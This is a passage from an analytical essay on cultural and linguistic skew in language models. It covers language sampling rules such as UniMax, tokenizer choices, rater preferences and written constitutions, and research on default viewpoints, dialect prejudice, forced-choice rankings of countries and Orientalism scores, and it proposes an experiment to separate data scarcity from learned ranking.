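After filtering, a developer can show the model some languages more often than their share of the text. The usual rule raises each share to a power. If language l has a share p_l of the text, its share of training is q_l = p_l^α / Σ p_k^α, where the sum runs over all languages. A power of 1 keeps the corpus's proportions, and a power of 0 would give every language the same share. Google's mBERT used 0.7 and its later mT5 used 0.3.

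Suppose a corpus has two languages, the smaller with 1 per cent of the text. At a power of 0.7, the smaller language's share of training is 0.01^0.7 / (0.01^0.7 + 0.99^0.7) = 0.040 / 1.033, or about 4 per cent. At 0.3 it is about 20 per cent. The gain is much smaller when there are many small languages, as in the last two columns of the table, which assume that English has half the text and fifty other languages have 1 per cent each.

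| Power | Small language, one of two | Small language, one of fifty | English, beside the fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |

Increasing the small languages' share of training means leaving out some English text and repeating text in the small languages. Suppose a two-language corpus holds a trillion tokens, 10 billion of them in the smaller language, and the developer trains on a trillion tokens. If each language is sampled in proportion to its share of the corpus raised to the power 0.3, training repeats the smaller language's text about 20 times and leaves out about a fifth of the larger language's text.

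Real corpora are more extreme. English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba in mC4, and a power of 0.3 reduces the ratio in training to about 31. But with a budget of a trillion tokens, training then repeats the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. The model begins to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting new Yoruba text. Chung and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this in the smallest of three models but a clear one in the largest. They also cite evidence that repeating 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times can harm a model as much as halving its size, so the model may also work less well for speakers of other languages.

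UniMax, an alternative way to divide training text among languages, limits how many times a model trains on the same text. It starts with the smallest language and gives each one an equal share of the remaining budget. Whatever a language can't use within the limit goes to the others. For example, suppose the budget is 900 units of text, the limit is four passes, and three languages have 10, 400 and 5,000 units. The first language's share is 300, but it can use only 40, so the other two get 430 each.

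UniMax beat the older rule on the tests in the study and narrowed the gap between English and Yoruba without signs of memorisation. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) later found that UniMax also gave the best mixtures for English and multilingual data in a different set-up. So a more even mixture can improve performance. It is hard to know whether today's largest models use anything similar, because their developers rarely publish the proportions.

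### Preferences built into the design

The developer also chooses the sample of text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. When Chung and colleagues sampled languages more evenly, scripts such as Devanagari, used for Hindi, got more entries in the vocabulary and the Latin script got fewer. If the vocabulary's size is fixed, reducing the number of tokens needed for Hindi text tends to increase the number needed for English.

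A larger vocabulary eases this conflict, but it requires somewhat more computing and doesn't solve everything. In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) summarise research by Naous and Xu on Arabic. Tokenizers poorly handled some Arabic words that have several meanings, and could confuse Arabic words with words from other languages in the same script. These problems can get worse as the vocabulary grows.

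*Language modelling bias* is a preference for some languages that comes from how a tool works rather than from a shortage of text. Some translation systems, for example, translate French into Italian through English. French and Italian have different words for a male and a female cousin, but English has only one, so the translation loses the cousin's sex. Collecting more French and Italian text won't fix this as long as everything passes through English, so the developer can't blame the loss on the text available on the web.

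A model's design can also favour languages with little power. White and Cotterell (2021) trained small models on artificial languages that differed only in word order. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did better with sentences that begin with the verb, as in Welsh and Irish, than with sentences in English word order. It would be strange to call this skew a hierarchy that places Welsh speakers above English speakers.

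### Raters and written values

In post-training, the developer chooses who compares answers and what instructions they follow. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early example, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used data that was more than 96 per cent English. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, only 17 per cent were American, 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent were Bangladeshi. But the contractors followed guidelines from OpenAI's researchers, so we can't infer from their nationalities whose standards the model learned.

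Training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of raters prefer. Developers commonly score answers so that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer advice to live independently over advice to move in with one's parents. The scores then differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(0.85/β), where a smaller β gives the scores more influence. If the model first gave each answer half the time, it will recommend independence 84 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, and 97 per cent at β = 0.25. If 70 per cent of raters instead preferred the advice to move in with one's parents, the model would recommend that at the same rates.

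Some developers also train models on a written statement of values. Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude, from 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It also included instructions to choose the answers least likely to offend a non-Western audience, so its writers had clearly thought about cultural skew.

Replacing such a document can change a model without making it less capable. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics. Because only Americans took part, the experiment can't show what Jordanians would have written or how a model trained on their principles would behave.

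### Whether similar data can give different skews

If training text alone determined the skew, models trained on the same text would lean the same way. *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) may be relevant here because it found large differences between well-known models. Mehmetcik had six models play out a maritime crisis based on disputes in the eastern Mediterranean, in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Another model scored their statements from 0 to 1 for threats and ultimatums. Meta's Llama 4 was more threatening in Turkish than in English (0.765 against 0.645), while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less threatening in Turkish (0.185 against 0.480). GPT-4o hardly changed (0.520 against 0.505).

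Mehmetcik suggests that companies differ in how well their post-training covers languages other than English. His study can't establish this, because Llama 4 played Greece and GPT-4o played Turkey, and the role may explain some of the change. Ten games per language are also too few to detect a small effect, and he rightly calls the GPT-4o result inconclusive. In an earlier run, GPT-5.5 had become much more threatening in Turkish. He attributes the difference to improvements between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is the older model.

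The study shows that the language of a conversation affects some models more than others, but not why. Nobody outside Meta and OpenAI can check how similar their training data were. A threatening tone in Turkish also isn't the same as distance from Turkish values.

Two models that share an origin make a better comparison. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) includes a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra Chinese training, which leaned strongly towards Chinese values, while most Western models leaned towards American ones. The base Llama 3, before any assistant training, leaned less strongly than most Western models. Later training can therefore substantially change a skew left by pretraining, although the extra training included new Chinese text as well as new guidance.

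### One common lean and several local ones

Developers might build their own culture into their models. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour relational ones such as harmony. They attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback.

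*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave two questionnaires about morality to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans. For example, the models shared Americans' greater acceptance of homosexuality and casual sex, and their disapproval of corporal punishment. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average (on a scale from −1 to 1), and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese made the answers only slightly less American.

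Both findings can be true. On a scale of how much harmony is valued, where the average American scores 0 and the average Chinese person scores 10, American models might score 1 and Chinese models 2. The Chinese models would then score higher than the American ones, but all of them would still be much closer to the average American. The study by Kan and colleagues is a four-page workshop paper, so it is weak evidence about how large the difference between Chinese and American models is.

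Other evidence that models lean towards their local culture is mixed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that DeepSeek's answers did not match the values usually attributed to Chinese culture, though DeepSeek's and Qwen's answers taken together did. A match that depends on two models' differences cancelling out is weak evidence of a national pattern. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models generally have more knowledge of Chinese history and literature, but this doesn't show that their answers reflect Chinese values.

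In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues found that models were biased towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, but also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. The skew that models share therefore doesn't simply favour the West over everyone else.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why Chinese models share the lean, because the companies keep their training data secret. The models may have learned from English text or from the output of American models. Developers also reward "harmless" answers, and the Americans in the study rated avoiding harm above every other moral concern, while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Rewarding harmlessness may therefore move a model towards American opinion, even though the principle sounds neutral. If so, Chinese companies chose to reward harmlessness, but probably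 not for the American values that came with it. The lean would then have persisted despite a 2023 Chinese government rule that requires models to embody socialist values.

Local leans needn't form a hierarchy by themselves. A newspaper in Helsinki prints more Finnish news than one in Amman, but that doesn't rank Finnish readers above Jordanian ones. But a country gets a model with a local lean only if somebody can afford to adapt or build one. The United States and China have many developers, while most countries have few or none, so a user in Ghana mostly chooses between models that lean toward other countries. Several local leans can then be part of one global hierarchy, because the power to create them is unequal.

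### Could an equally capable model have had less skew?

The final step of a disparate impact claim can distinguish chosen skews from unavoidable ones. In this step, the claimant proposes an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, apply it to prediction software and call such an alternative a *less discriminatory algorithm*. One is often possible because two programs can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people.

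Finding the best alternative can be impractically hard in theory, but Laufer and colleagues found that generating random variants of a program and comparing them sometimes reduced the disparity without hurting performance. By this reasoning, a skew was avoidable if the developer could have built an equally capable model with less of it. UniMax suggests that some of the skew in older multilingual models was avoidable, at least once the method existed.

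The test is easy to cheat. Laufer and colleagues show that a rule can be perfectly accurate on one set of people and have no disparity on another if it treats the two sets separately, though it would be useless for anyone new. Similarly, a developer could train a model to give balanced answers to ten survey questions without changing its other answers. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory algorithm, and that courts also need a standard of reasonableness.

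Their analysis also takes the training data and what the model should predict as given, although they note that a claimant could challenge both. Many of the important choices in building a language model are about these two things. It is also harder to define "equally capable" for language models. A new mixture of training data may improve a model's Hindi and weaken its English, and no score determines how much English a given improvement in Hindi is worth.

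Retraining one of the largest language models even twice is expensive, unlike retraining a credit-scoring program a hundred times. But developers already try out data choices on smaller models. *Data, Data Everywhere* compared mixtures using a model with 8 billion parameters, and adding a test of cultural skew to such experiments would cost comparatively little. Small trials can mislead, though, as with the harm from repetition, which became obvious only in the largest model.

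### The developers' case

The developers' best defence is that some languages have little text to train on. The figures for mC4 imply that it contains only about 105 million characters of Yoruba. Even if a model trained on all of that text four times, Yoruba would make up about 0.01 per cent of a trillion-token training run, assuming an average of four characters per token. No sampling rule can raise that share much without heavy repetition.

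Languages also compete for a model's limited capacity, so adding one may weaken others. That is a good reason for caution about adding languages, but it doesn't always favour English. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment with 22 languages in which only four, including English, made the model worse at the others on balance.

Developers can also point to demand. Testing a model and hiring raters may cost nearly as much for a language with a million speakers as for one with a hundred million. Users also don't always want a chatbot to imitate them. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, which is a reason to train a model to understand their variety of English without necessarily writing in it. But current sales are a poor measure of demand, because few people will pay for a model that works badly in their language.

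These arguments excuse a good deal of the skew against the smallest languages. They are much less convincing for Arabic and Hindi, which have hundreds of millions of speakers and far more text than Yoruba, or for a filter that discards good writing its developers have already collected.

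## Whether models rank cultures or only know less about some

A shortage of Yoruba text may excuse a developer whose model has little information about Yoruba weddings, but not one whose model has plenty and still describes the weddings as backward. Both problems produce bad answers, so counting errors alone doesn't distinguish them.

### What each explanation predicts

According to the scarcity explanation, a model gives worse answers about some cultures because its training data contains too little about them. If this is right, those answers should be wrong or vague, and they should improve as developers add text about those cultures.

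According to the ranking explanation, the model's answers put one culture above others. One sign would be an *unmarked default*, a viewpoint treated as normal without being named, as when "a wedding" means a white dress and a tiered cake and every other kind of wedding needs an adjective. Another would be lower esteem for a culture that the model describes just as accurately. The pattern should also persist after developers balance the data. The explanation covers only patterns in the answers, so it doesn't require the model to have opinions of its own.

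| What researchers can check | If the model only knows less | If the model ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about the less documented culture | Many, but fewer as text grows | Possibly few |
| Viewpoint when the user specifies none | That of the culture with most text | The same culture's, even with balanced text |
| Esteem where knowledge is equal | Equal | Lower for one culture |

A default viewpoint is fairly weak evidence that a model ranks cultures, because a model trained mostly on American text will tend to write like an American whether or not the text ranks anybody. Lower esteem for one culture than for another, when the model has equal knowledge of both, is stronger evidence because a scarcity of text gives no reason to expect it. Anderson's hierarchy of esteem would also take this form in a model's answers.

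### Where scarcity explains the skew

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced a model's answers back to its training text. They had OLMo-7B, a small model with a public corpus, write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model named more of the dishes and garments it had memorised for a culture if the corpus mentioned that culture often, and it named none for some rarely mentioned cultures. It also favoured extremely common items whatever the culture. A shortage of training text about some cultures would produce this pattern, though the result covers only one model.

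Plum and colleagues describe similar results from CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions about 45 regions. People answered about 92 per cent correctly. On the hardest version, GPT-4-generation models scored between 30 and 60 per cent, and they did worst on regions with less training text, such as the Middle East and North Africa.

However, missing information can't explain all the errors. In another test that Plum and colleagues describe, models judged whether behaviour in short stories from 75 countries was acceptable there. Even when the researchers supplied the local norm, the best model was right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for people. The remaining errors could easily come from poor reasoning.

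### Writing as an insider or an outsider

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, tested whether models treat one culture as the unstated default. They gave 4,000 prompts to GPT-4o and small models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each prompt asked for an interview between a reporter and a local person in one of ten countries. Another model, which the researchers had checked against two human annotators, judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider.

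On average across the five models, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 11 per cent of the scripts set in the United States. The figure was 36 per cent for India, 47 for China, 53 for Russia, 61 for Zambia and 83 for Papua New Guinea. The Chinese models followed the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, wrote as an outsider in 45 per cent of scripts set in China but only 9 per cent of those set in the United States.

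The gap between the United States and everywhere else is large and appears in all five models, so the models probably do default to the United States. Scarcity of text could still explain much of the gap. Many people in India write in English, and a model trained on their writing can imitate an Indian reporter in English. Russia has far more web text than Pakistan, but most of it is in Russian, and on average the models treated Russia as slightly more foreign than Pakistan. The models' treatment of a country may depend on how much text its own people have written in the language of the interview.

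Wan and colleagues tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of the bias by giving ChatGPT relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit before it wrote. In this preliminary experiment, the extra information did not reduce the bias, which counts against the simplest version of the scarcity explanation, that the model merely lacks facts. But an encyclopedia explains a country to strangers, so a model that copies its tone will sound like an outsider even with all the facts right. Passages from interviews by local journalists would have made a better test.

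An outsider's viewpoint also doesn't have to imply a low opinion of a culture. A reporter who asks how a ceremony works may be more respectful than one who pretends to know. The choice of topics is more worrying. Words such as "individualism" and "inclusion" were typical of the American scripts, while "tribes" and "ceremonial" were typical of those for Papua New Guinea. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the reporter asks Americans about their personal growth and Chinese and Pakistani people about their traditions. This treats Americans as individuals and the others more as representatives of a culture, which is closer to a difference in esteem.

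Plum and colleagues mention research that suggests how a default viewpoint could become a ranking of cultures. Many models without post-training continued sentences about "we" more favourably than sentences about "they", whichever group each word referred to. If the same thing happens in longer texts, a model that usually writes as an American could describe everyone else less favourably without having learned negative associations with any particular culture. Wan and colleagues did not test this.

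Their remedies show why a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In the most successful case, Meta's Llama reviewed its own draft for fairness and rewrote it, which cut the gap between the United States and the other countries by 90 per cent. But its outsider share rose from 13 to 77 per cent for the United States and from 56 to 85 per cent for China. The model now took an outsider's position on almost every country, which is the levelling-down problem again.

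### Arab and Western names in Arabic text

Developers can't blame too much English text for a skew that also appears in models trained only on Arabic. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models in Arabic, including several trained only on Arabic text. They collected sentences from Twitter that made sense only with an Arab name, dish or place, removed that word, and compared the probabilities each model gave to Arab and Western words in the gap.

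Naous and colleagues score a model by the share of Arab-Western word pairs in which it gives the Western word the higher probability. With 50 words of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs per sentence. A model that adapted perfectly to the Arab setting would score close to 0 per cent, and one that ignored culture altogether would score about 50. The models scored between 40 and 65 per cent on average. Most of this result is therefore a failure to use the context, although Naous and colleagues call it a preference for Western words. Only the scores well above 50 show such a preference. Models trained on several languages mostly scored higher than the Arabic-only ones.

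The Arabic-only models probably did badly because so much Arabic text is about the West. Naous and colleagues trained simple word-counting models on six Arabic corpora and gave them the same test. Arabic Wikipedia, which developers usually treat as high-quality text, scored as the most Western, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets were the least Western. A developer who added more Arabic Wikipedia to balance the languages could make this skew worse.

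In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) later found a cause other than ranking. They asked models to pick out the name of a place, person or dish from the same passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 96 per cent of Western places but only 81 per cent of Arab ones. In English the figures were 99.9 and 98.6 per cent, so the model's difficulty was mainly with the Arabic words.

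Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, the name of a rice dish, also means "flipped". The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". A Western name written in Arabic letters seldom has another meaning. The largest models found about 70 per cent of the common Arab place names that had a second meaning, and close to 90 per cent of those that didn't. If the tokenizer gives a word with two meanings a single token, the model receives the same token whichever meaning the writer intended.

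Models did badly on names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, as the scarcity explanation would predict. But they also did badly on names that appeared more than a million times, because such common words tend to have several meanings. A gap can therefore persist or even grow as text accumulates, even when nothing has ranked Arabs below Westerners. Persistence is evidence of ranking only if researchers have excluded other causes, such as words with multiple meanings.

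Ambiguity doesn't obviously explain the evidence about esteem, and Naous and Xu leave that question for future work. In the earlier study, Naous and colleagues had models write stories in Arabic about characters with Arab or Western names. The Arab characters were more often "poor", typically born into a modest family, while the Western ones were more often wealthy or likeable. Describing a character as poor doesn't imply a low opinion of them, but describing one as likeable is close to expressing esteem.

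The same study put Arab and Western words into otherwise identical sentences and asked models whether the mood was positive or negative. Nearly all the models misread positive sentences as negative more often when the word was Arab. Double meanings probably don't explain this for personal names, since many Arabic names are compliments, such as Karim ("generous") and Jamila ("beautiful"). The cause may instead be that Arab people and places appear more often in the corpus in reports of war and hardship. To find out, researchers would have to count how often they appear near such subjects, which Naous and colleagues say still needs doing.

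### Judging people by their dialect

The best evidence that models rate one group below another despite similar knowledge of both comes from a comparison within one country. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in mainstream American English. In one set, the paired texts had the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer had and, in an imaginary trial, whether the writer was guilty.

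The models associated the African American texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. They convicted the writers of these texts in 68.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.1 per cent for writers of mainstream English. In a separate test about a murder case, they chose the death penalty for writers of the African American texts in 27.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.8 per cent for writers of mainstream English.

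When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved these answers but had not removed the prejudice against African American English. Larger models processed the dialect better, yet their hidden prejudice was stronger. The scarcity explanation predicts instead that models' judgements would become fairer as they learned the dialect.

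These models are several generations old, and the trials were artificial, since courts don't ask chatbots for verdicts based on tweets. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues applied similar tests to newer models in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). All the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias also affected the models' decisions about those speakers. Unlike in the American study, telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them the dialect did. Post-training may have reduced overt bias about race without doing the same for dialect.

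Bavarian speakers live in one of the richest parts of Germany, so a low opinion of dialect speakers doesn't always depend on their wealth. It could come from the dialect having low standing in schools and offices.

### Asking for a ranking outright

Some researchers have asked models to rank groups directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in two countries, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of each pair and combined the answers, so that a habit of choosing A wouldn't look like a preference. They then estimated each outcome's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often.

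"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) fits the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility a model assigns to N lives in a given country. It then calculates an exchange rate between two countries by setting their utilities equal. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

The exchange rate can make a weak preference look enormous. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With d = 0.5 and a = 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth 2.7 in the other. If a is 0.2, the same d gives a rate of about 12. A small a means that the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, so such a model would produce a huge exchange rate even if it used nationality only as a tie-breaker.

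The order also fits poorly with the cultural skew. GPT-4o's default answers on values are far closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, and in interviews it writes as an American, yet its choices put Pakistani lives above American ones. If these choices reveal a hierarchy, it differs from the one that concerns critics of Western bias.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o for the same 11 countries but let it answer "no preference". It did so for every pair. When they removed that option, an unequal order of countries reappeared. (They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so this was not an exact repetition.)

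Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and different labels for the options. None of these checks let the model give a neutral answer, and a stable order can still come from a habit of breaking ties. Someone who must choose between two identical cups may always take the left one without thinking it better.

A tie-breaking tendency can still matter. A program that must shortlist 10 of 200 applicants can't return "no preference", and if it always breaks ties in the same direction, the same people will lose each time. The neutral answers may also partly reflect post-training, like the favourable adjectives in the dialect study. The neutral answers are therefore reassuring about ordinary conversation, but much less about uses that require a choice.

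*The Silicon Gaze* (2026) by Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham reports a much larger set of forced choices. They asked ChatGPT more than 20 million questions about countries, cities and neighbourhoods, such as which of two places has smarter people. Rich Western places tended to rank high, and much of Africa ranked near the bottom for intelligence.

Forcing a choice can explain why there is a ranking, but not why the ranking follows wealth. If ChatGPT had picked at random, the differences would have averaged out over so many questions. It might have picked whichever place appeared more often in its training data, in which case scarcity of data would still explain the ranking. Asking the opposite question helps to separate familiarity from esteem. If a model names France over Chad both for smarter people and for more stupid people, it is choosing the more familiar name. If its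 answer changes to Chad for more stupid people, it has learned to rank the countries by esteem. Even then, a ranking that appears only when a researcher demands one would be weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats a user from Chad who wants help with an essay.

### How unstable the measurements are

Changes much smaller than removing an option can also alter a result. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and varied the format by reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for the answer's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the survey, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

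Indirect tests were unstable too. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job application letters that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The choices changed when the researchers told the models to answer as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, or to explain their reasons before choosing.

They also found that models were poor at imitating particular countries. Even with the better of two kinds of prompt, the models' answers were on average nearly twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved very close to Jordan on the cultural map when told to answer as a Jordanian. Both findings can be true because the map reduces ten questions to two numbers. Errors on individual questions can cancel out, so a model can be close to a country on the map even if many of its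 answers are wrong.

Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over many formats. If answers vary across formats with a standard deviation of 0.15, a single format can't reliably detect a difference of 0.114 between countries. The average over 25 independently chosen formats has a standard error of 0.15 / √25 = 0.03. But averaging can't remove a flaw that all the formats share, such as the lack of a neutral option.

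Large differences are safer to rely on. The shared lean towards self-expression was still visible despite the noise that Nguyen and Ahmad reported. Outsiders made up 11 per cent in American interviews and 83 per cent in Papua New Guinean ones, a difference too large to be noise of this size.

### A score built from a theory

A consistent measurement can also fail to separate ranking from other things. In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Western writing presents the Middle East as uniform, passive and in need of explanation by Westerners. In *Computational Orientalism*, Shahid (2026) turned this theory into seven scales from 0 to 3. She held 140 conversations in English with GPT-4 and 140 with Falcon3-7B, a small model from Abu Dhabi, and had Claude score them. GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon 2.18.

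Both models scored about 2.5 on a scale that measures whether an answer uses Western ways of analysing politics as if they were the only ones. Shahid considers this her most reliable finding, because the models' difference in size can't explain a result they share. In 88 per cent of conversations, GPT-4 acknowledged the region's diversity but still generalised about it.

However, the score has no baseline. Many English-language answers about Swedish or Brazilian politics would also use Western political science without comment. If those answers also scored 2.5, the score would reflect a general habit of English prose rather than a low ranking of the Middle East. Shahid included questions that compare the region with the West, but a fair baseline would need separate conversations about other regions, with scorers who don't know the theory.

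Some questions also encourage the answers that the score penalises. One asked how people frame citizens' contributions to political debate differently in "Middle Eastern" and "Western" contexts, which is hard to answer without treating each region as a unit. GPT-4 scored 2.57 in that conversation, partly for calling political participation in the Middle East "restricted" and "closely monitored", which is accurate for a number of countries there. The score therefore can't distinguish an accurate description from a disrespectful one.

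Shahid acknowledges most of the limits. A single AI system did the scoring, she did not measure its agreement with independent human scorers, and Falcon might have done better in Arabic. She also says that the patterns could come from the theory instead of the models. The scores varied, and GPT-4 received 0 on every scale in one conversation, so the method doesn't find Orientalism everywhere. It is useful for choosing passages for people to read closely, but the averages are weak evidence that a model ranks cultures.

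### An experiment that could decide the matter

When Naous and colleagues compared six Arabic corpora, they changed only the training text and kept everything else the same. But they used word-counting models, which can't take a quiz or judge an essay. A similar experiment with modern language models could separate scarcity from ranking. Researchers would choose two communities that both write a great deal, such as Americans writing in English and Egyptians writing in Arabic, and prepare three corpora:

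- *The web's proportions*, with far more American text than Egyptian text.
- *Equal amounts*, which the researchers get by discarding American text until the quantities match.
- *Equal amounts and equal regard*, where they also match the subjects and remove text until each community receives praise and contempt equally often.

The researchers would train several models on each corpus, with the same design but different random starting points, and compare them before any post-training to keep raters' preferences out of the result. They would also leave ambiguous names out of the tests and try a range of tokenizers, so that the problems Naous and Xu found weren't mistaken for prejudice.

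The researchers would test each model in three ways. A quiz would measure how accurately it answers questions about each community. Stories about a wedding or family dinner, with no culture specified, would show its default viewpoint. To measure esteem, the researchers would give it job applications or essays that differ only in the names, in many formats, with and without a neutral answer option. They would compare esteem only on subjects where its quiz answers were equally accurate across communities.

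If models no longer rated some cultures above others once the amounts of text about each were equal, scarcity would be the better explanation. If the difference disappeared only after the researchers had also balanced praise and contempt, the models would have learned a ranking from what people wrote. If it remained even then, the cause would probably be the models' design or some feature of the texts that the researchers had failed to match.

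Testing a model's default viewpoint could give a different answer from testing how favourably it describes each culture. Models trained on equal amounts of Egyptian and American text might write from an Egyptian viewpoint about half the time and still describe Egyptians less favourably, because their training data would include what Americans wrote about Egypt. They might also keep an American default but describe everyone with equal respect.

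Among modern language models, the Arabic-only ones that Naous and colleagues tested come closest to such an experiment. Their results show that training only on Arabic text doesn't by itself make a model adapt to Arab settings. But the researchers used existing models, which differed in many ways besides their training text, and did not compare the esteem models showed for cultures about which they had equal knowledge.

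Balancing regard would be the hardest part. Someone has to decide which passages are contemptuous, and a program used for this may have learned the same prejudices as the models under test. Readers from both communities could label a sample to check the program against. Results from small models also might not hold for larger ones, in which Hofmann and colleagues found stronger hidden prejudice, so the researchers would need to train models of several sizes.

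If scarcity is the cause, developers should be able to reduce the skew by collecting more Arabic text, provided enough of it is about Arab life. If models instead learn the ranking from what people write, more text of the same kind would reinforce it.
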